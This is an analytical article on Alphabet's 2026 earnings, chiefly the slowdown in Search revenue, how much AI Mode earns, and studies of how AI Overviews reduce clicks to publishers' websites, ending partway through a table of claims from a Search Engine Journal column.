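On this measure, growth did not slow in July. The yearly growth rate fell two percentage points because growth in the second quarter of 2025 had been two points higher than in the first.

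The third quarter was weaker even after this adjustment. The 2025 figure is 14.5% before rounding, which brings two-year growth down to 28%, so the drop is two or three points. This drop is smaller than the five-point fall in the yearly rate, but too large for rounding alone to explain.

Search revenue rose by only about $80 million, or 0.1%, between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with about 4% between the same quarters of 2025. The World Cup doesn't explain the difference, because it ran from 11 June to 19 July and so fell almost equally in both quarters.

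Exchange rates explain some of the five-point fall in Search growth. Alphabet reports in dollars, so when the dollar is strong, a sale in euros or yen adds less to its revenue. Ashkenazi said that exchange rates had added one percentage point to Alphabet's total growth in the second quarter and would slightly reduce growth in the third, mostly in Search and YouTube ads. One point of Alphabet's revenue a year earlier was nearly $1 billion. If all of that gain fell on Search and YouTube ads, which had brought in $64 billion, it added about 1.5 points to their growth. The change from a gain to a small loss might therefore account for about two of the five points.

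YouTube ads offer a rough comparison for Search because AI Mode doesn't directly affect them. Cobb (2026) reported in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* that YouTube's ad revenue grew 9%, down from 13% the quarter before. Since YouTube ads slowed too, a shared cause such as currency or advertisers' budgets probably contributed to the slowdown in Search. The comparison isn't perfect, since Ashkenazi had said the World Cup helped YouTube ads in particular.

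Together, the harder comparison and the currency change could account for most of the fall in revenue growth from 17% to 12%. But they don't explain why growth slowed when Google says searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. All else being equal, faster growth in searches should have raised revenue growth.

### Clicks and prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing divides the growth into the number of ad clicks and the average price of a click. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and cost-per-click rose 4%. Multiplied together, they match the revenue growth:

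1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12

For the first nine months of 2026, paid clicks were up 11% and cost-per-click was up 4%. If clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the nine months, they must have risen by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half. The second quarter fits that estimate. If the price of a click rose by 4% then too, the sum would be:

1.125 × 1.04 = 1.17

The slowdown was therefore in the number of clicks, while the price per click rose at about the same rate as before. This limits how much of the slowdown currency can explain, because a strong dollar reduces the dollar price of a click in Paris but doesn't change how many people there click. If currency did pull the average price down in the third quarter, something else pushed it up by about as much.

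Searches were growing faster than before and ad clicks more slowly, so the growth rate of ad clicks per search must have fallen. This is the best evidence in the filing that AI answers are changing how Google earns money, but it is indirect. Paid clicks include clicks on ads in Gmail, Maps and Play, and Alphabet doesn't report them separately for ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a drop in ad clicks on Maps would reduce the total in the same way as a drop in AI Mode.

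The average price is even harder to interpret, because it can change even when advertisers pay the same prices for clicks. Suppose Google sells 50 clicks at $1 and 50 at $3, for an average of $2. AI answers then satisfy some of the people who would have made the $1 clicks, and 20 of those clicks disappear. The average cost-per-click rises 12.5% to $2.25, while Google's revenue falls from $200 to $180.

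### What Google said AI answers earn

Google's statements about how much AI answers earn became less precise between 2025 and July 2026. In July 2025, Schindler told investors that Google saw "monetization at approximately the same rate" for AI Overviews as for traditional search. AdExchanger's *Alphabet’s Revenue Skyrockets, And AI Overviews Gobble More Of The Search Pie* called this a "mantra-like response" and reported that investors had trouble believing it.

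"Rate" would normally mean revenue per search. But three months later, Liz Reid said that additional searches were making up for fewer ad clicks. This implies that Google was earning less per search on some queries, unless the price of a click rose.

In July 2026 Schindler no longer compared the two. He said Google was "encouraged" by monetization on searches with AI Overviews, and that performance across the "holistic system" of AI Overviews and AI Mode was "robust". Only the second statement covered AI Mode, and it combined AI Mode with AI Overviews, which reached about twice as many people. Nobody on the call asked what AI Mode earned by itself.

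On 28 October, Schindler gave several reasons for the slower growth in Search revenue, including the "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*. The other reasons TechSpot reported were currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) covered the statement the same day. Google did not say how much less AI Mode earned or how much of the slowdown it caused.

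This doesn't contradict what Schindler said in July, which was about AI Overviews. AI Mode almost certainly earned less than ordinary Search in July as well. Google had started showing ads in AI Mode only in late 2025, and in many countries it showed none. By October, enough people were using AI Mode for its lower earnings to affect the total.

Schindler also defended AI Mode. "Many of these queries are upper funnel queries", he said, "allowing us to capture new, high-value commercial intent". Marketers picture buying as a funnel, with many vaguely interested people at the top and a few ready to pay at the bottom. Someone who asks what to consider when choosing a running shoe is near the top. Advertisers usually pay less for that person's click than for one from someone searching for a particular shoe in size 9, because it is less likely to lead to a sale.

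If Schindler is right, AI Mode's reported earnings may understate its value. A person might ask AI Mode about shoes, then search for the chosen model two days later and click on an ordinary ad. Google would count that revenue under traditional search, although the conversation led to it. AI Mode can also reduce Google's revenue if it helps the person choose and they then go directly to the shop's website without clicking on an ad.

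### How searches can grow faster than revenue

Suppose people used to make 100 searches, each of which earned Google one unit of revenue. After AI Mode arrives they make 120, of which 90 are ordinary searches and 30 are AI Mode queries. An AI Mode query earns half as much:

(90 × 1) + (30 × 0.5) = 105

Google has not published AI Mode's share of searches or its earnings per query, so the numbers in this example are invented. Searches grow by 20%, but revenue grows by only 5%. Revenue per search therefore falls from 1 to 0.875, although ordinary searches earn the same as before.

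In this example AI Mode has still increased Google's revenue. It took away 10 ordinary searches, worth 10 units, and brought in 15. Whether it does so in general depends on how much an AI Mode query earns:

| Earnings of an AI Mode query, compared with an ordinary search | Total revenue | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | −4% |
| 50% | 105 | +5% |
| 80% | 114 | +14% |
| 100% | 120 | +20% |

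AI Mode adds revenue when this percentage is higher than the share of its queries that replace ordinary searches. In this example, 10 of the 30 queries are replacements, so the break-even point is one third. Schindler said in October that most AI Mode queries are incremental, so fewer than half are replacements. AI Mode is therefore adding revenue if its queries earn at least half as much as the searches they replace. If they earn less than that, it could be adding or losing revenue, depending on the exact figures.

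Schindler's phrase "lower monetization" may mean that revenue would have grown faster if AI Mode earned as much per query as ordinary Search, which is true in every row of the table except the last. It may also have a more worrying meaning, that revenue would have grown faster without AI Mode, which is true only in the first row.

The searches that AI Mode replaces may also have earned less than average, since many are probably long questions that Google used to struggle to match with ads. If each of the 10 lost searches had earned 0.4 units instead of 1, Google would have lost only 4 units to gain 15.

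### The fall in the share price

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October. According to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026), its Class A shares closed down 12.6% at $283.82 the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Rijo puts the loss in market value at $482 billion.

If Search had grown 17% again instead of 12%, it would have brought in about $2.8 billion more in the quarter, or about $11 billion over a year. Alphabet's market value fell by more than 40 times that amount. A drop that large makes sense only if investors also lowered their expectations for later years.

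Investors had other bad news to consider, however. Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, while analysts had expected about $3.01. Most of that gap probably came from an $8.66 billion fall in the value of Alphabet's investments in other companies, which was about $0.70 per share before tax. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Alphabet said capital spending would rise significantly again in 2027. It is impossible to tell from the share price how much of its fall was due to AI Mode, though slower growth in Search matters more when the company is spending so heavily.

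Some later coverage made the results sound worse for Search than they were. Landymore, drawing on a *New York Times* report, wrote that fewer users were seeing and clicking on the ads, but Alphabet's paid clicks were up 8%. Clicks may well have fallen as a share of searches even though the total rose.

Landymore also noted that Search's share of Alphabet's revenue had fallen below half for the first time. It was 49.7%, down from 52.8% in the second quarter. Search revenue didn't fall, but Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI services, added $5.9 billion between the two quarters, about 75% of the increase in Alphabet's total revenue.

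### A delay or a lasting loss

The October results could mean that people have moved to AI Mode faster than Google has added ads, in which case revenue will catch up. They could also mean that searches answered by AI will keep earning less even after Google has finished adding ads.

Several facts support the first. In late October Google was still extending AI Mode ads to more countries and to follow-up answers. AI Mode queries from countries without these ads bring in no ad revenue. Suppose two thirds of AI Mode queries come from places with ads, and those queries earn 75% as much as an ordinary search. The worldwide average is then 50%. If Google introduced ads everywhere else and did equally well there, the average would rise to 75% with no improvement in the ads themselves.

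Google went through a similar change in the early 2010s, when many searches moved from computers to phones. Ad clicks earned less on phones, and Google's average cost-per-click fell for several years, but revenue kept growing strongly because the number of clicks rose so much. This time growth in clicks has slowed, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, Forrester (2026) argued that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown were temporary. The exception is presumably AI Mode, since exchange rates reverse and the hard comparisons with 2025 will pass. AI Mode's lower earnings could well last, because an ordinary results page sends people elsewhere for the answer, sometimes through an ad, while AI Mode gives them the answer directly, so fewer of them need to click on anything.

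Some advertisers are already spending less. Marshall Evans, who manages search ads for small businesses, told the *New York Times* that one client had cut its monthly budget from $2,000 to $500 in a year and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. That is only one client, and the price of a click rose 4%. The price would probably be falling if many advertisers were leaving Google's auctions, though it could hold up for a while if small advertisers left and large retailers kept bidding. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told the newspaper that Google was turning the best business in the world into one "that doesn't have the same advantages".

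The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is a delay, Google should earn more per AI Mode query as ads spread, and growth in paid clicks should pick up within a few quarters. The gap in revenue per query between AI Mode and ordinary Search should also be smallest in the United States, where Google has shown ads in AI Mode the longest. Alphabet could settle this last point by publishing Search revenue by country, since its current regional figures include Cloud.

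If the loss lasts, revenue per search will keep falling as people use AI Mode more. In the example above, AI Mode handled a quarter of searches and revenue per search fell by 12.5%. If AI Mode handled half of searches and still earned half as much per query, revenue per search would be 25% lower than before.

Lower revenue per search isn't necessarily bad for Google, though. Follow-up questions probably count as queries. If a conversation of 2.5 queries replaces one ordinary search, and each query earns 40% as much as that search did, Google makes the same amount as before (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), even though revenue per query has dropped by 60%. Revenue per task, such as choosing a pair of shoes, would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

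Alphabet's accounts only partly show how AI answers affect profit. In the second quarter, operating profit at Google Services, the division that includes Search, rose 20% on revenue growth of 15%, so AI answers were not obviously reducing it. In the third quarter, the division's profit margin fell from 41.8% to about 40.7%. But Alphabet reports shared AI research separately, in a category that lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter. Google Services' profit therefore excludes part of the cost of developing the models that write the answers.

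Search's year-over-year comparisons will get harder because it grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. To keep two-year growth at 29%, it needs to grow by about 10% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and about 8% in the first quarter of 2027. The press would probably call either result another slowdown, even though two-year growth would be unchanged. Growth well above those rates would support the idea of a delay, especially if it came from paid clicks, which exchange rates don't affect.

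## Clicks from AI answers to websites

The paid clicks in Alphabet's accounts are clicks on ads, but Google's results also bring websites unpaid, or organic, clicks. Many publishers depend on organic clicks for readers, and they fear losing those readers when Google answers the question itself. On the July call, Pichai said that AI features send websites billions of clicks a week. Search Engine Roundtable printed his full statement in *Google Ad Revenue Up 14.5% With Revenue Up 24%* (2026).

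Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, had made the same claim on LinkedIn and X on 17 July, five days before the call. He was replying to people who asked whether AI meant nobody would click through to websites anymore. According to *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, Google spoke up only because the *New York Times* had asked for comment.

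### How much is "billions"?

Fox wrote on LinkedIn that Google Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day and that its AI features send billions a week. The daily figure was at least a year old, as Reid (2025) had used it in August 2025 in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Reid also said that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where the user doesn't quickly return to the results. Reid's post gave no numbers for either trend, and "relatively stable" could probably describe a 5% fall.

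In July 2026 Google made the weaker claim that it still sent billions of clicks to websites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) noted that the company did not say it was sending more clicks than before.

Southern examined both figures on 18 July in Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*. Google gave no baseline for either figure, and Southern found no earlier click figure for AI features in its posts or its executives' statements, so nobody could tell whether clicks were rising or falling. Google also didn't explain how it had counted or give a denominator, such as the number of AI answers people saw. Website owners couldn't compare the claim with their own traffic, because Search Console didn't show clicks from AI features. It had begun to show some owners their impressions in those features, meaning how often Google displayed a link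 to their site, by page, country and device.

Southern also pointed out that the two figures don't show what share of Google's clicks comes from AI features. If "billions" can mean anything from 2 to 10 billion, the range is enormous:

| Clicks from AI features | All Search: 2 billion a day | 5 billion a day | 10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion a week | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 billion a week | 36% | 14% | 7% |
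| 10 billion a week | 71% | 29% | 14% |

Outside data can narrow this a little. Google counts more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. In a 2026 study by SparkToro, an audience research firm, 32% of searches led to a click, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. At that rate, about 31 billion searches a week would lead to at least one click, and AI features would supply between 6% and 32% of the total. These figures are rough because SparkToro counted clicks on ads and on Google's own services, such as Maps, and because one search can lead to several clicks.

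Google could settle the matter by publishing:

- the total number of organic clicks to websites each month, starting before it introduced AI Overviews in May 2024
- clicks from AI Overviews and from AI Mode separately, with the number of answers each product gave
- a definition of these clicks, including whether they cover ads, YouTube and news headlines that appear inside an Overview
- the change in clicks by type of site, such as news, shops and forums
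- the results of a holdout experiment that counted users' clicks on all websites

The experiment would be the most useful, because a click on a link in an Overview may replace a click on an ordinary result. Suppose people make 3 billion clicks a week on links in AI answers, but would have made 2.5 billion clicks on ordinary results without those answers. Fox's figure would be true, but the AI features would have added only 0.5 billion clicks.

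### Google adds clicks to Search Console

Google announced the AI reports on 3 June in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) and made them widely available at the end of August. The reports still did not include clicks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had already set rules for how Google treats publishers in Search. In its notes on those rules, the CMA says Google should provide clicks and click-through rates for AI features separately from organic search, Search Engine Journal reported in June. Google had until 3 December to give UK publishers click data. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that as of 2 November Google still had nothing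 to announce.

Google added click data for sites worldwide on 1 December, two days before the deadline. In the announcement, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, Google repeated the claim of "billions of clicks to the web every week" without giving a more exact number. It also reported for the first time that half of the sites with daily impressions in AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall.

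Because these reports count impressions of a site's links, the click-through rate is usually much lower than the share of AI answers that lead to a click. If each answer links to ten sites and each link has a click-through rate of 0.9%, answers produce an average of 0.09 clicks each, or about one click for every 11 answers.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, gathered data from ten sites with a total of 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks. The combined click-through rate was 0.15%, but individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. The combined rate for the other nine works out to about 0.66%, more than four times the rate for all ten.

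Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, looked at ten sites and found that their combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half that from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, looked at a group of sites and found that AI impressions had risen on all of them while click-through rates had fallen on most.

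These results and Google's statistic can both be true. Google counted every site equally, whereas a combined rate mostly reflects the biggest sites, and the rate was no better for the other half of sites. Some sites also have a low click-through rate from Search overall, which makes it easier for the rate from AI features to be higher. Search Engine Roundtable gets a click-through rate of 0.7% from AI features and 0.4% from Search overall, which Schwartz called "really bad".

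Site owners can now see their own clicks, which addresses one of Southern's complaints, but the global total is as vague as it was in July. Someone who reads the AI answer and leaves doesn't appear in any site's click count, so the reports also can't show how much traffic AI has displaced, as Wilson-Beales points out.

### A site that opted out

Before December, a site owner could estimate clicks from AI features by opting out of them and measuring the change in traffic. In October, *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) described a test of this kind by the search consultant Cyrus Shepard. He compared one site's clicks and impressions before, during and after the opt-out, and estimated that its links in AI features had a click-through rate of about 0.9%. AI features had supplied about 8% of the site's impressions.

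*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) appears to describe the same test. If so, links in AI answers made up 8% of the site's impressions and 21% of its clicks, which means they drew more than twice as many clicks per impression as the site's average link.

Shepard was more surprised that clicks on the site's regular listings also fell during the opt-out. He suggested a "halo effect", in which people who see a name in the Overview are more likely to click on it further down the page. That is plausible, but the test covered one site, which published new posts during the test. Search Console also didn't yet separate AI clicks from others, so Shepard had to estimate how much of the total fall came from each source.

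### Do people click less when an Overview appears?

A site's click-through rate in AI features doesn't measure how many people would have clicked on an ordinary result if there had been no Overview. To estimate that, researchers have to compare searches with and without Overviews.

The Pew Research Center measured clicks using browsing records from March 2025. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* reports that the sample covered 68,879 searches by 900 American adults. About 18% of the searches produced an Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which has the same figures, warns that the data can't show cause and effect.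 Google decides which searches get Overviews, and it may choose searches that would lead to few clicks anyway.

Pew's 1% is hard to reconcile with Fox's claim. If Overviews appeared on 18% of Google's 96 billion weekly searches and 1% of them led to a click on a source, that would be about 170 million clicks a week, far short of two billion. People may click on these links much more than they did in early 2025, since Google has made them more prominent. AI Mode may supply many of the clicks, or Google may count links that Pew didn't. Google's definition of a click could help explain the gap.

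An experiment can separate the effect of an AI Overview from the effect of the question being searched. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a computer. Each participant kept a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual.

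Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 organic clicks per search, and people whose extension had hidden it made 0.61. Overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without any click. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, as expected if Overviews caused the difference. Clicks on ads didn't change.

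A June revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Removing the Overviews raised organic clicks from 0.38 to 0.61, an increase of 61%. Search Engine Journal mistakenly reported this increase as 38%, which was the paper's original figure for the fall.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many of these people dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the change. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than the control group, but they were probably the people who liked AI Mode best, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

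PPC Land set Fox's claim beside a larger number, a 58% lower click-through rate for the top-ranked page when an Overview appears. It comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, and rests on 300,000 keywords. In December 2023, before Overviews existed, the top result for the affected keywords had a click-through rate of 7.3%. By December 2025 it was 1.6%. Ahrefs didn't blame Overviews for the whole drop, because the rate for informational keywords without Overviews had also fallen by about half. It used that fall to estimate what the affected keywords would have got without Overviews:

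expected rate = 7.26% × (3.89% ÷ 7.57%) = 3.73%

The actual rate of 1.57% is 58% below the estimate for 2025. Ahrefs describes this as a loss of 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could "historically earn", which isn't quite right, because the fall from the historical rate is 78%. The estimate also assumes that both sets of keywords would have declined equally, but keywords that attract Overviews may have been losing clicks faster for other reasons.

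The experiment is better evidence than the 58% figure, but in both studies the highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs found smaller reductions for lower results, down to 30.5% in sixth position, and Agarwal and Sen found the largest effects on the first three results.

Click-through rates may also have started to recover. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) tracked 53 brands and 5.47 million queries from January 2025 to February 2026. On queries with Overviews, the organic click-through rate fell from 3.2% to a low of 1.3% in December 2025, then rose to 2.4% two months later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). Seer, a marketing agency, labeled queries by whether they had an Overview in the latest check and applied those labels to every earlier month.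 Some queries labeled as having an Overview may not have had one in early 2025, so the figures combine the effect of Overviews on clicks with the spread of Overviews to more queries.

### Google's objections

Google has disputed studies like these since 2025. In the August post, Reid wrote that third-party reports of dramatic declines often relied on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples", or on changes that happened before Google introduced the AI features. Fox had made the point about timing on a podcast that May.

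These are fair objections to some of the evidence. A news site that lost half its visitors since 2023 might have lost many of them to social media or a change in Google's rankings. But the objections don't apply to Agarwal and Sen's study, which compared random groups over the same weeks.

Google also argues that the lost clicks had little value because Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, sees that it isn't useful and goes straight back. If so, the remaining clicks should be better on average. But Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reported in July that the updated experiment found no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on site or returns to search. People were also just as satisfied with Search without Overviews.

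The experiment left out phones, used paid volunteers, and lasted only two weeks, which may be too short for people to form new habits. Agarwal and Sen found that removing Overviews didn't change how often people searched, whereas Google says people search more as they get used to its AI features.

### Clicks per search and total clicks

That disagreement matters because websites live on the total:

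total clicks = searches × clicks per search

Google tends to talk about total clicks and its critics about clicks per search, so both can be right. For example, if people make 25% more searches but click 20% less on each, websites get as many clicks as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* similarly concluded from Reid's post that if searches are rising and total clicks are stable, clicks per search must be falling.

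The experiment's 38% loss of clicks on the 42% of searches with Overviews is a loss of about 16% overall, if other searches usually lead to a similar number of clicks. Google would need 19% more searches to make up for it. With Overviews on only 18% of searches, as in Pew's data, the loss would be 7%, and searches would have to grow by just over 7%. Reid's claim of stable clicks was therefore easier to believe in August 2025 than it would be now.

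The increase in searches that Google estimates is too small to make up for the lost clicks. In July 2025 Pichai said Overviews had led to over 10% more queries of the types that show them. With 10% more searches and 38% fewer clicks per search, websites would get 32% fewer clicks from those types of query (1.10 × 0.62 = 0.68). These searches would have to increase by 61% for websites to get as many clicks as before.

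The growth needed is even higher using SparkToro's figures. The share of searches with at least one click fell by 22.9% between 2024 and 2026, so total searches would have had to rise by about 30% in two years to keep the number with a click unchanged. That is possible but would be fast for such a large product. Some of the fall may come from people splitting one question into several searches, which lowers the share with a click without reducing visits to websites.

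Studies of total visits mostly cover particular kinds of site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb* reports estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb that organic traffic to news sites fell from a peak of over 2.3 billion visits in mid-2024 to under 1.7 billion. *The zero-click era*, a summary by the marketing agency Digitaleer, cites data published by the Reuters Institute showing that Google referrals to publishers fell 33% in a year. Neither figure shows how much of the decline AI caused, and Similarweb's exaggerates the decline because it is measured from a peak.

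*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It compares search visits to Wikipedia articles in English with visits to articles in other languages, before and after Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024. English articles lost visits relative to the others. The data ends in December 2024, before AI Mode existed.

Reid attributed such losses to people moving to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts, which shifted traffic from some sites to others. This could keep the total number of clicks from Google stable even while newspapers lose a third of their search traffic.

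### Leaving Google, or only its AI answers

Some large publishers have threatened to leave Google Search. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co., told the trade magazine *Adweek* in July that the company was prepared to leave within six to twelve months. Search Engine Journal's *Search Growth Slows, Publishers Weigh Leaving Google* also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Politico and Reuters were considering limits on Google's crawler, the software that collects pages for Search. People Inc., a magazine publisher, said blocking Google entirely was an option, and Reddit was reconsidering a licensing deal worth $60 million a year.

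A publisher that leaves Search loses clicks from ordinary results as well as from AI answers, so these statements may partly be an attempt to get Google to pay. Reed's own deadline is in the first half of 2027.

Google now offers a less drastic choice, a switch in Search Console that lets a site keep its content out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google developed it under pressure from the CMA and made it available worldwide on 31 August. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites which opt out will get no traffic or impressions from these features, and that Google won't use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search.

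Few publishers seem to have used Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off". Publishers didn't want to give up traffic they couldn't measure. They also dislike having a single switch, since a site can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Google has until March 2027 to offer controls for individual pages.

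With the December data, a publisher can at least add up the clicks at risk. Suppose a site gets 100,000 clicks a month from Google, including 15,000 from AI features. If a third of those readers would find the site through ordinary results anyway, it loses 10,000 clicks by opting out. If Shepard's halo effect is real and ordinary clicks also fall by 5%, the loss rises to 14,250. Wilson-Beales warns that the site may also lose its place among the Top Stories headlines inside Overviews, although Google hasn't confirmed this.

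A publisher gains little by opting out alone. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks recovered because the whole Overview disappeared. When one publisher opts out, it loses its links in the Overview, but Google can still show one based on other sites, as it did during Shepard's test, and readers can still stop there. Opting out would work better if many publishers did it together, because Google would have less material to write from, but each publisher would do better by waiting for the others to opt out first.

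## How Search Engine Journal read the call

Search Engine Journal published two quite different interpretations of the July call. Southern, its news writer, treated the call as business news about slightly slower growth in Google's main source of revenue. Haynes, the consultant, saw it as evidence that Google was changing its purpose from helping people find information to getting things done for them.

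### Slower growth and website traffic

On 23 July, Southern reported in Search Engine Journal that growth in Search revenue had eased after four quarters of acceleration. In the first quarter, Google had named retail, finance and health as the industries behind the growth. In the second, it added technology, media and entertainment to the list and dropped health. Southern pointed out that Google gave no figures for any industry in either quarter and didn't say how much revenue came from AI Max.

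Southern warned readers that a strong quarter for Google doesn't necessarily bring more visitors to their sites, and told them to check their own traffic data. This was good advice, because Google's ad revenue can grow even when the clicks it sends to websites don't. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced organic clicks but not ad clicks.

Southern had given a similar warning in Search Engine Journal after the fourth-quarter 2025 results, when Pichai said Google had seen no sign that its AI features were taking searches away from its older product. But Southern also wrote in that article that the revenue figures supported Google's claim that AI expands search activity. Revenue alone can't show that, because it also depends on ad clicks per search and ad prices.

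In his weekly roundup for Search Engine Journal on 24 July, Southern called the slowdown "one data point, not a trend". His caution was justified, since growth over two years hadn't slowed. He had told readers that the key question was whether growth had slowed temporarily or for longer, but neither article mentioned Ashkenazi's warning that Search would face harder comparisons from the third quarter. That warning was the most useful information on the call for answering the question, because it made a lower growth rate in October likely even if nothing went wrong.

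The roundup put the results alongside three disputes between Google and other parties:

- A US judge dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results automatically, though Google could revise some of them.
- The European Commission fined Google €890 million, of which €460 million was for favoring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results.
- Large publishers were considering whether to leave Search or limit Google's access to their pages.

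Southern concluded that the old exchange of content for traffic was "being repriced from every direction at once". That describes the publishers' demands well, but the other two disputes less so. The SerpApi ruling is about whether outsiders can copy Google's results pages, and the fine is about how Google treats competing services and app developers.

A week before the fine, the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymized data on queries, clicks and the position of results with eligible rivals, including some AI chatbots. That order could matter more for checking what Google tells investors, because those companies could see some of the patterns that Alphabet's executives describe without numbers, although they might not be free to publish them.

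### The remark about Gemini 4

Southern also wrote a Search Engine Journal article about Google's models, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*. The headline makes Pichai's answer sound worse than it was. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier, meaning among the most capable AI models. Pichai replied that Google was still there in many respects but had to improve at coding, especially agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task by itself.

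Pichai then turned to "the next generation of frontier", which he said would take much larger base models. A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Google had just begun pretraining Gemini 4, which Pichai said it would need "to compete at that frontier level".

He was therefore talking about future competition, but someone who saw only the headline might think he had admitted that Google was already out of the race. Southern made the timing clear in his first paragraph by referring to the "next frontier", but he left out the word "next" in his roundup a day later.

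Southern included other evidence that Google had fallen behind. In May, Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship of its current series, in June, but in late July it was still testing the model with partners. Bloomberg reported that poor coding performance had contributed to the delay. Pichai had said on a podcast in May that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding. In June, two senior researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, left for OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the new Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a coding test, up from 37% for the previous version.

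The delay mattered less to Search than to Google's sales to programmers, because Search ran mostly on the smaller Flash models. Coding ability still matters because Google wants Search to write small programs on the spot, and agents that work through many steps need similar skills.

Southern called Gemini 4 "more of a long-term goal", but it arrived within three months. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that a small group of cybersecurity partners was getting the model, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 13 October.

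### Haynes's argument

Haynes's column, which Search Engine Journal published on 28 July, starts with Alphabet's negative free cash flow. Haynes thought this showed confidence, though it worried many people. In her view, Alphabet was paying for the servers and data centers it needed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), its ultimate goal.

She expected the same progress in AI to change what websites are for. As AI Overviews get better at answering questions, fewer people may need to visit the pages the answers come from. Agents will also take over tasks people now do on websites, including shopping and paying. Haynes concluded that a site would be valuable if it helped people or their agents "accomplish something", and that owners should make their sites "actionable".

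For example, suppose a garden center's website has an article about pruning roses and a page for booking a gardener. Google can summarize the article so well that nobody opens it, but a person or an agent still has to book the gardener because Google can't do the pruning.

Haynes supported the idea of a change in purpose with two weaker points. She wrote that Google isn't primarily a search engine, but Search and related properties brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue that quarter. She also suggested searching for "search engines", because Google's homepage probably won't appear in the results. But Google has little reason to list itself for people who are already using it.

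Haynes also saw agents as the start of the "useful" part of Google's mission to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. That describes the change neatly, but the mission statement isn't evidence that Google's purpose changed in 2026. Google adopted it decades ago, when being useful meant returning a good list of links.

### Which claims came from the call

According to its title, the column covers lessons from the earnings call, but Haynes says in the text that she also drew on "recent Google communications". She doesn't always make clear which source each claim came from. The table sorts her main claims into those that executives made on the call, those that Google made elsewhere, and her own inferences.

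| Claim | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue rose 24% | On the call | Correct |
| Demand for Google's chips, models and computing exceeds supply | On the call | Correct |
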